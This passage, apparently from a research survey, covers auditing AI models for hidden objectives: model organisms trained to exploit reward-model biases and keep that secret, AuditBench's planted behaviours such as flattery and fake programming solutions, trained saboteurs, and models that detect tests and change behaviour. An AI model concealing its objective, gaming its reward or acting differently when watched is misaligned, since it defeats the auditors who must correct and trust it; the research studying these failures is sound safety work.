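Repairs have had mixed results. Developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove the preference for long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that these models now penalise length, and sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure to others, much as the packer models came to rely on certificates instead. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from inside reward models. They averaged a model's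 activations over answers with a feature and over answers without it, then deleted the direction in which the two averages differed. This reduced the biases for length, confident wording and answer position. It failed for the bias towards agreeing with users, because the models then also sided less often with users who were right, or got worse in other ways.

### A model trained to please its grader

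In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic made reward-model biases the secret in an auditing game. (Samuel Marks had also led the work on the profession classifier.) Their target was a *model organism*, a model that researchers train on purpose to have a known fault. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and describe three stages of training:

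1. The model reads synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models like chocolate in every recipe, however unsuitable, and film recommendations at the end of an answer. They dislike health advice that sends the user to a doctor.
2. The model learns to exploit most of these biases. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained it on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The replication used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
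3. The model learns to keep its objective secret when somebody questions it.

Both teams left five biases out of the second stage to test whether the model had learned more than a collection of habits. The model had read about these five in the documents but had never practised exploiting them. In the replication, the second stage still made it exploit them more often, so it had apparently learned something more general, such as "do what reward models like", and applied it to what it had read.

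The result depended on the training method. When the replication team trained a version only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the five biases less than before. They suspect that their filter had missed some examples where one of the five could have applied but the answer didn't use it, and that the model imitated those answers. Training on pairs avoids the problem because neither answer in such a pair uses the bias, so the model learns nothing about it from comparing them.

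A stricter test used preferences that appeared in no training document. The prompt contained several news articles, followed by a question about one of them. A different article mentioned that reward models favor some feature, such as bullet points. A model with a general objective should adopt a preference more readily when the article attributes it to reward models than to, for example, an academic reviewer. In the original model, from Anthropic's Claude Haiku line, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it hardly grew, so the evidence for a general objective is stronger in the original model.

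This makes the target harder to identify than a packer or a timestamp. An auditor who notices the chocolate and the film recommendations still has to work out why the same model has both oddities.

### What the auditors found, and with which tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. This is impressive for a blind audit, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team cannot repeat the audit blind once it knows the answer. Later work with the same model and its copy reveals more about each tool.

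An auditor can probe the model's behaviour outside the assistant role, where it learned to hide its preferences. The auditor has it write the user's next message or continue a text about an assistant whose odd behaviour has a root cause. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the continued texts. At those rates, an auditor would need about 100 user messages or 10 continued texts for a 70% chance of finding such information at least once.

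Neither technique worked on the copy, and almost none of the 100 samples from each were revealing. The result for the user messages may be due to chance, because if the true rate were 1.2%, a test of 100 samples would still find nothing revealing 30% of the time. Chance is practically impossible as an explanation for the continued texts, so the replication team had evidently trained its model to reveal its planted preferences less often.

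The original audit also used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the synthetic documents, which made it more likely to have a feature for the secret. The replication team used a ready-made autoencoder without this advantage. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, they found one that responded wherever the model exploited a bias: at a needless decimal place, a country's population in brackets, or an appeal to vote. But in the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology. The team already knew the secret when they read the list of features, and they acknowledge they can't tell whether this one would have helped an auditor who didn't.

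Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the human teams with AI agents so that the game can be repeated many times. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts and often stuck with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which one was right. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

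Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one published investigation, the agent examined features inside a model, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it questions. Gwak and colleagues' event-log audit also used internal evidence to form a suspicion and a separate test to settle it.

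The data search succeeded in large part because the experimenters had planted the secret using training documents that described the biases in plain words. Malware collections don't state that their benign files come from a different year than the malware, and ordinary preference data don't state that annotators like lists. An auditor of preference data has to suspect lists first and then count them, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

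### AuditBench: 56 models with 14 secrets

For a much larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and fake solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. They trained one model for each combination, 56 in total.

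The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each figure in the table is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, writing the user's turn, or choosing how an answer begins | 34.5–35.0% |
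| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how an answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty" steering, which pushes the model's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are the same as the three that had no effect, except that a second language model writes many varied prompts and runs them all. The technique was already useful, but the agent didn't use it well. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without the second model, the agent never tried the tool.

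Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can surface good evidence without making the auditor more successful. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the behaviour. For a model whose replies grew more cheerful as a conversation went on, the Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Honesty steering hurt the audits because it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent pursued those.

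Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than today's best models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents. But the problem isn't limited to weak agents, since Gwak and colleagues' SHAP ranking also looked reasonable until they examined individual programs.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which were trained with conversations and the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.8 points, and no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

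Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that used activations helped there, but when the helper had the model write user messages, the model made up users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs.

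### No list of suspects

Malware auditors already suspected that classifiers used packers as a shortcut, and they could tell from the file format which bytes were irrelevant. An auditor could test within minutes whether a language model has a hidden preference for chocolate in recipes, but nobody would think to include it in a list of things to test.

Language models can now suggest some of the biases to test for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases of a reward model and refine them repeatedly. This uncovered known biases and also showed that a leading open reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Redundant spacing is about the closest text equivalent of a file artefact, since anyone would agree that it shouldn't raise the score. Yet it was missing from earlier lists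 of suspected biases, such as length and flattery.

A longer list of candidates also produces more false alarms, and the auditing games provide little information about them. AuditBench gives the agent ten guesses and counts a run as a success if one is right, without penalizing wrong guesses. This scoring is reasonable if somebody will test all ten, but it doesn't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model. In the packer experiments, by contrast, false alarms on benign files were the main result.

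In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. With only two harmless models, an auditor who wrongly accused half of all such models would still clear both a quarter of the time. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five models that misbehave when oversight seems low with a control that learned good answers to the same prompts, which is a useful design for measuring false alarms.

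### Is a planted behaviour like a natural one?

Planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces that a naturally learned behaviour would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 model organisms with the original models they were trained from. The average difference in activations on the first five tokens of random web text was enough to reveal the topic of the training. Adding this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by talking about cakes. An agent given this information was more than twice as successful at identifying the training objective as agents that could only chat with the models. An auditing tool that succeeds on such a model may therefore have detected traces of the planting rather than the behaviour itself.

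The traces seem to come from training on one narrow topic, and in that study, mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. Mixing was less reliable in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). Across eight comparisons, it made the behaviour harder for an activation oracle to detect in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. From the resulting 61 models they made 96 "students" by training a different base model to imitate each one's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the students. The rate was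 10.8% in models that had learned the behaviour as part of their ordinary preference training, which is probably the most realistic method. Behaviours that are equally common in models' answers can therefore be several times harder to read from the activations of some models than others, and the usual ways of planting behaviours make them relatively easy to read.

Planted behaviours can also be hard to find for unrealistic reasons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that the training used to plant a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities, including its ability to explain itself in conversation. They planted three biases in medical answers, favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. They trained only the final choice of answer, not the written reasoning.

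An agent then audited 163 versions of these models, starting from ten biased answers, so it had more help than the teams in the original game. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Without internal tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the model's reasoning mentioned the bias. Damage to the model had no consistent effect. Models that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the racial bias, but models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about the gender bias.

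*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, including Marks, 2026) looked for natural behaviours instead of planted ones. The team ran models 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations. A language model then picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. No one had to suspect variable names in advance, and the renaming itself tested whether they caused the error.

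Karvonen and colleagues then asked an agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in words gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The researchers suggest that a planted secret stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, as when a model's activations represent cake while it processes text about physics. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs tended to include both the cause and the behaviour, but the third tool's descriptions connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

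This result is a serious warning about tools that did well on planted behaviours. But AuditBench tests whether a tool helps find what is odd about a model, while Karvonen and colleagues test whether it helps explain why a model gave a particular answer. A tool could fail at the second task and still help with the first. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that anyone who can run the model could simply try the edit, so their test is only a proxy for cases where no clean edit exists, which is where internal tools would be most valuable.

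Researchers who plant behaviours have responded to the charge that their models are unrealistic. The team that replicated the auditing game argues that exploiting reward models is a known problem in leading models, that their own model applies its objective to biases it was never trained to act on, and that it withstands ordinary questioning. These points justify the choice of behaviour well, but they are less convincing about how the model acquired it, since real models don't normally learn a reward model's biases by reading descriptions of them. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. They recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which method produces models most like future ones. Szablewski and colleagues want these tests to include students too.

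Anthropic also concedes that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but points out that knowing what was planted makes it possible to measure what an audit misses. One of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic then used the agent on Claude 4 before release, and it found several behaviours that nobody had planted, including what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Agents tested on planted behaviours can therefore find natural ones too, but nobody could measure how many the agent missed in Claude 4 because there was no known list to check against.

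## When a shortcut is part of the meaning

After showing that a model uses a feature, an auditor still has to decide whether the model should use it. This is easy for redundant spacing in an answer but harder for the word "not" in a film review, because a model will make mistakes if it either treats every "not" as a complaint or ignores the word. Language researchers have proposed several formal definitions of a spurious feature, and the same word can be spurious under one definition but not under another.

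### Suspecting every word that predicts the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, make the strictest proposal. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature gives any information about the label by itself. With two equally likely labels, this means

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for every feature }x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the presence of a word and $y$ is the label. Any word that breaks this rule is suspect, even "amazing" in a film review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use the correlation. Their rule is for data meant to test whether a model understands language.

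Even a slight bias in collecting the data breaks the rule. Suppose "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, but whoever collects them discards each negative review containing it with probability $r$. Of the remaining reviews with "amazing", a share of $1/(2-r)$ is positive. For $r$ = 0.1 this is 52.6%. Nobody could distinguish that from chance in 100 such reviews, but in 10,000 it is more than five standard errors above 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

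Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, a dataset for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Very many of its 28,000 words failed, including "for", "to" and "near". To see whether models use such correlations, the researchers gave a trained model one word at a time as its only input. The words most strongly linked to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the most weakly linked words did. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

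Their analysis also suggests how to repair a dataset by editing its examples. If 70% of the reviews containing a word are positive, and every edit reverses the label but keeps the word, then 30% of the edited reviews will be positive, which is just as uneven. If the edits reverse only half of the labels, 50% will be positive. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits reversed the label a little less than half the time for a typical word, most of the correlations between words and labels disappeared, but they remained in a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label.

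### What "not" does to a review

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that a word can predict the label without affecting it, and can also affect the label without predicting it. A simpler version has only four possible reviews and two invented collections of 1,000 reviews each.

| Review | Sentiment | Uneven collection | Balanced collection |
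|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | 450 | 250 |
| Not bad | Positive | 50 | 250 |
| Bad | Negative | 300 | 250 |
| Not good | Negative | 200 | 250 |

In the uneven collection, 200 of the 250 reviews with "not" (80%) are negative. A model that labels every review with "not" negative and all others positive gets 65% right. In the balanced collection, "not", "good" and "bad" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, all three words are suspect in the uneven collection and none are in the balanced one. But in both collections, deleting "not" from any review reverses its sentiment.

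Now suppose reviewers like pizza, so 80% of the reviews that mention it are positive. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label as well as "not" predicts a negative one in the uneven collection. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of a review. Eisenstein calls a label *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature never changes the correct label.

He recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the correct answer. Counting words can't identify these features, because someone has to judge how a change would affect the answer. Removing every correlation is also impractical. Even in this small grammar, all the words become uninformative only if negation is perfectly balanced in both classes, and a larger grammar adds more such conditions.

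### Needed but not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the effect of a change into two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that the correct label changes when someone replaces the word with another that fits. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label produces the label in question:

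$$\mathrm{PN}=P\bigl(Y_{\text{without}}\neq y\mid\text{word present},\,Y=y\bigr),\qquad\mathrm{PS}=P\bigl(Y_{\text{with}}=y\mid\text{word absent},\,Y\neq y\bigr)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label of the original text, and $Y_{\text{without}}$ and $Y_{\text{with}}$ are the correct labels after the replacement or addition. Joshi and colleagues call a feature more spurious the further its PS falls below 1, and they distinguish two kinds of spurious feature. Irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a review, have both probabilities close to zero. Other features, such as "not", are necessary but not sufficient, so even an ideal reader has to use them together with the surrounding words.

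The definition of PS gives an odd result for the four reviews in the table. The only positive review without "not" is "good", and adding "not" always makes it negative, so "not" is fully sufficient for a negative label. Adding "not" also turns "bad" into "not bad", so by the same reasoning it is fully sufficient for a positive label. The definition therefore doesn't count "not" as spurious, although a reader can't tell the right label from that word alone. The result is more sensible for longer reviews, where adding "not" to "a brilliant film, and it is long" can produce "a brilliant film, and it is not long", which is still positive, so PS is lower.

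### The same questions for files and biographies

These definitions were written for text, but an auditor can ask the same questions about features from the earlier audits.

| Feature | Task | Predicts the label? | Would changing it change the correct answer? | Could it still be evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused byte in the DOS header | Detect malware | Hardly | No | Hardly |
| Falsified compile date | Detect malware | Yes | No | Sometimes |
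| Signing certificate | Detect malware | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gender in a biography | Name the profession | Yes | No | Yes, but using it may be unfair |
| User's stated opinion | Answer a factual question | If the user is often right | No | Yes, if the user knows the subject |
| User's stated opinion | Write a speech defending it | Not applicable | Yes | Needed |
| "Not" | Judge a review | Depends on the collection | Usually | Needed |

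Changing a program's date or removing its signature doesn't affect what the program does when it runs. Under Joshi and colleagues' definitions, a certificate is therefore as irrelevant as an unused byte, but few malware analysts would accept that.

The definitions don't capture the difference because a certificate is more like a symptom than a cause. A thermometer reading is good evidence of an illness, even though lowering the reading doesn't cure it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious, since lighting the beach with a lamp doesn't change the tide, but it is stable enough to help predict the tide.

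Eisenstein allows for such cases by reversing the question when the label is the cause. The question becomes whether a harmless program's author would have falsified the date, rather than whether a new date would make a program harmless. Some would, as in the reproducible builds, so a false date is weak evidence of malware. A valid certificate is stronger evidence that a program is harmless, because malware authors find it harder to get one. How much stronger depends on how publishers and attackers behave, which no formal definition can establish.

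The table also shows that a feature can be part of a text's meaning without being necessary to classify it. Gender is part of what a biography means, but changing the person's gender wouldn't change their profession, which is why Marks and colleagues could improve the classifier by switching off gender features. Shortcuts therefore lie on a scale from artefact to meaning, and some of those in language models fall in between.

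### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A sentence pattern is a fairly superficial property of a text, since the same pattern can express many meanings. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn to associate such patterns with subject areas. It defines a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb.

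They took facts from a database based on Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording neutral, roughly "X is associated with Y", so that the words didn't reveal the subject. They trained the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 such examples. Then they asked for the same facts in the subject's usual pattern (in-domain) and in another subject's pattern (cross-domain). They also varied the wording in four ways, which they illustrate with the question "Where is Paris located?" The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct answers across the three instruction-tuned models.

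| Wording | Illustration | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

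Shaib and colleagues controlled which pattern went with which subject, much as the packer researchers controlled which packer went with which label. The fall from above 0.9 to about 0.4 or 0.5 is good evidence that the models relied on this pairing. The antonym results suggest that some words that should have changed the meaning had little effect on the models' output.

The results are less clear about the sentence pattern itself. A model that relied only on the sequence of parts of speech would also have done well with random words, but those scores were very low, so the models probably used the pattern together with much of the familiar wording. The neutral wording causes another problem, because it leaves the pattern as the main indication of which fact the model should give. "Paris is associated with" could refer to the city's country, mayor or river. A model trained on these examples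 has to use the pattern to choose, so the pattern is partly a shortcut and partly an instruction.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. When they used synonymous wording to ask about the sentiment of short messages, accuracy fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was 0.33 in both settings.

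These drops are weaker evidence because of how the researchers sorted the prompts. They counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A model that failed with the original wording will often fail with synonyms too, whether or not it associates patterns with subjects. The samples also seem small. All four of GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on this task are multiples of one eighth after rounding, which would fit a test of only eight prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they can't confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models. In a separate case study, they found that borrowed sentence patterns could also change how often a model refused harmful requests.

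### Signs that a conversation is a test

Any sign that a conversation is a test is another shortcut that falls between artefact and meaning. These signs can include a multiple-choice layout, an implausible story or a statement that somebody will grade the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that detects such a sign may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences. In either case, the test no longer measures how the model behaves in ordinary use.

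In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured this in 35 open models, most of them small by current standards. They gave the models harmful requests with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader.

However, compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the added sentence described the situation as real. The models may therefore have reacted to any hint that the answer mattered, not specifically to the idea of a test. The result also depends on how compliance is measured. These figures come from a language model that judged the answers, while a keyword search found almost no difference between the plain requests (17.9%) and those that mentioned a grader (17.4%).

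Layout and context usually go together in test data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated them by rewriting ordinary user messages as benchmark questions. A probe trained in the usual way on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests. It missed every line in a set of casual dialogue taken from a benchmark. A more academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to recognise the layout.

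When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of layout and context, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and none of the dialogue lines. She concludes that the probe had learned the context. That conclusion may be too strong, because all the casual test lines were opening lines of dialogues from one dataset, and such lines needn't contain anything about a test. The probe could have learned that dataset's style instead. Both results also show only what a probe can read from the activations, and the model may not use that information.

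Larger models may use more of a text's meaning. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Noticing that a scenario is strange requires understanding it. Models also respond to writing style, which mixes layout and content. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models' estimates of the chance that they were being tested rose by 13% to 27% when the context was written in the style of AI researchers.

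### Changing the feature without changing the answer

An auditor can overwrite an unused header byte and check that the verdict stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an *invariance test*. A *sensitivity test*, which checks that a small edit changes the answer, suits a necessary word like "not" better. But a model that calls every review with "not" negative would pass, because it correctly changes its verdict when "not good" becomes "good". To expose this shortcut, the auditor has to keep "not" and change another word, for example by turning "not good" into "not bad".

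Changing the rest causes other problems, as Joshi and colleagues found with word overlap. Natural language inference models tend to predict that a sentence follows from another if it uses mostly the same words. RoBERTa-large, an older language model, got 56.2% of the exceptions right in a test set written to expose this tendency, compared with 93.6% of those in an ordinary test set. The special set contained grammar that is rare in the training data, such as certain passive sentences, which may partly explain the low score.

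Removing a feature from inside the model has the same problem. Joshi and colleagues planted "!!" in inference examples as an irrelevant shortcut, then used a method that repeatedly deletes whatever part of the model's activations reveals a chosen feature. Deleting "!!" hardly affected accuracy, but deleting word overlap reduced it a lot, because the model needs to compare the words of the two sentences to judge them. Removing most of the information about overlap took around 300 rounds, so damage to other information may explain some of the drop.

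Balancing the training data doesn't remove a necessary feature from a model. After Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels, "!!" became much harder to read from the model's activations, but word overlap remained as easy to read as before. So an auditor who finds a feature for "not" inside a repaired model can't conclude that the repair failed.

### One place or many

The compile timestamp occupies four known bytes, even if other columns contain traces of it. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so it can't be located in any single token. The sentence patterns that Shaib and colleagues studied are similar, because replacing several words with synonyms leaves the pattern intact. Attribution scores for single tokens are therefore poorly suited to both kinds of shortcut.

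The same shortcut can also be concentrated in fewer tokens in one model than in another. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) applied integrated gradients to two models that had to decide whether a prompt was a test. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary infer that the smaller model looks for particular formatting cues, while the larger one reads the whole context.

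That would fit the other evidence on test recognition, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. They also used a baseline of zeros, which did badly on BERT when Bastings and colleagues tested it with planted words. Their interventions are more informative. Across six models, rewriting the prompt to remove typical test phrases changed the verdict from "test" to "ordinary use" for 48% of the prompts. Pushing the activations away from "test" changed it for 27%, and doing both changed it for 71%. Removing the visible cues often didn't change the verdict, though rewriting a prompt may also change its meaning.

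### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

Experts can usually settle a question about a DOS header byte by checking the file format. They agree less about certificates, as the packer audits showed, and network data also leaves room for judgement despite its public standards. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in encrypted traffic by ranking packet fields by how strongly they predict the label. A person then decides whether the network protocol gives any reason for a field to predict it. The researchers sort the suspected shortcuts into fields that leak the label, values specific to one machine or session, and low-level settings that reflect the network environment. They argue against deleting every suspected field regardless of context, and suggest converting some absolute values into relative ones instead.

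The four complaints that Bell and Wang found in machine-learning papers conflict when a model uses gender to predict someone's profession from a biography. Gender doesn't determine anyone's profession, so it is irrelevant in that sense, and using it could harm male nurses looking for work. But most nurses are women in many countries, so the correlation may well hold in new data, and a person who had to guess might use it too. An auditor who cares only about accuracy on new data could reasonably keep a feature that an auditor concerned with fairness would remove. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable is a judgement made in context, not a fixed statistical property.

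### Relevant in one task and not in another

A malware detector has one task, so its developers can delete a column such as the compile date without harming other uses of the model. Investigators can still read the date from the file when they reconstruct an attack. A language model uses the same weights for every task. In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, the Spanish words for "the doctor" have to be masculine or feminine. A model without any information about gender could not correctly translate a sentence about a particular woman, even if removing that information made it fairer when sorting biographies. A model that ignored users' opinions would be less likely to agree with their mistakes, but it couldn't help anyone defend a view.

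Eisenstein suggests, without testing the idea, that looking at many tasks together might also help identify shortcuts. Neither of the two properties he analyses distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious", since both words can predict sentiment and changing either can reverse it. People still feel that a model should connect "delicious" with sentiment and use "wasn't" only to reverse other words. A preference for features that directly inform only a few labels might justify this. "Delicious" mainly informs sentiment, while negation matters in almost every language task and shouldn't directly indicate a particular answer in all of them.

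If a feature is useful elsewhere, the repair has to break its connection with one label but keep the feature. Shaib and colleagues recommend doing this for sentence patterns by making them more varied within each subject area of the training data, so that a model can still recognise a pattern but can no longer use it to guess the subject.
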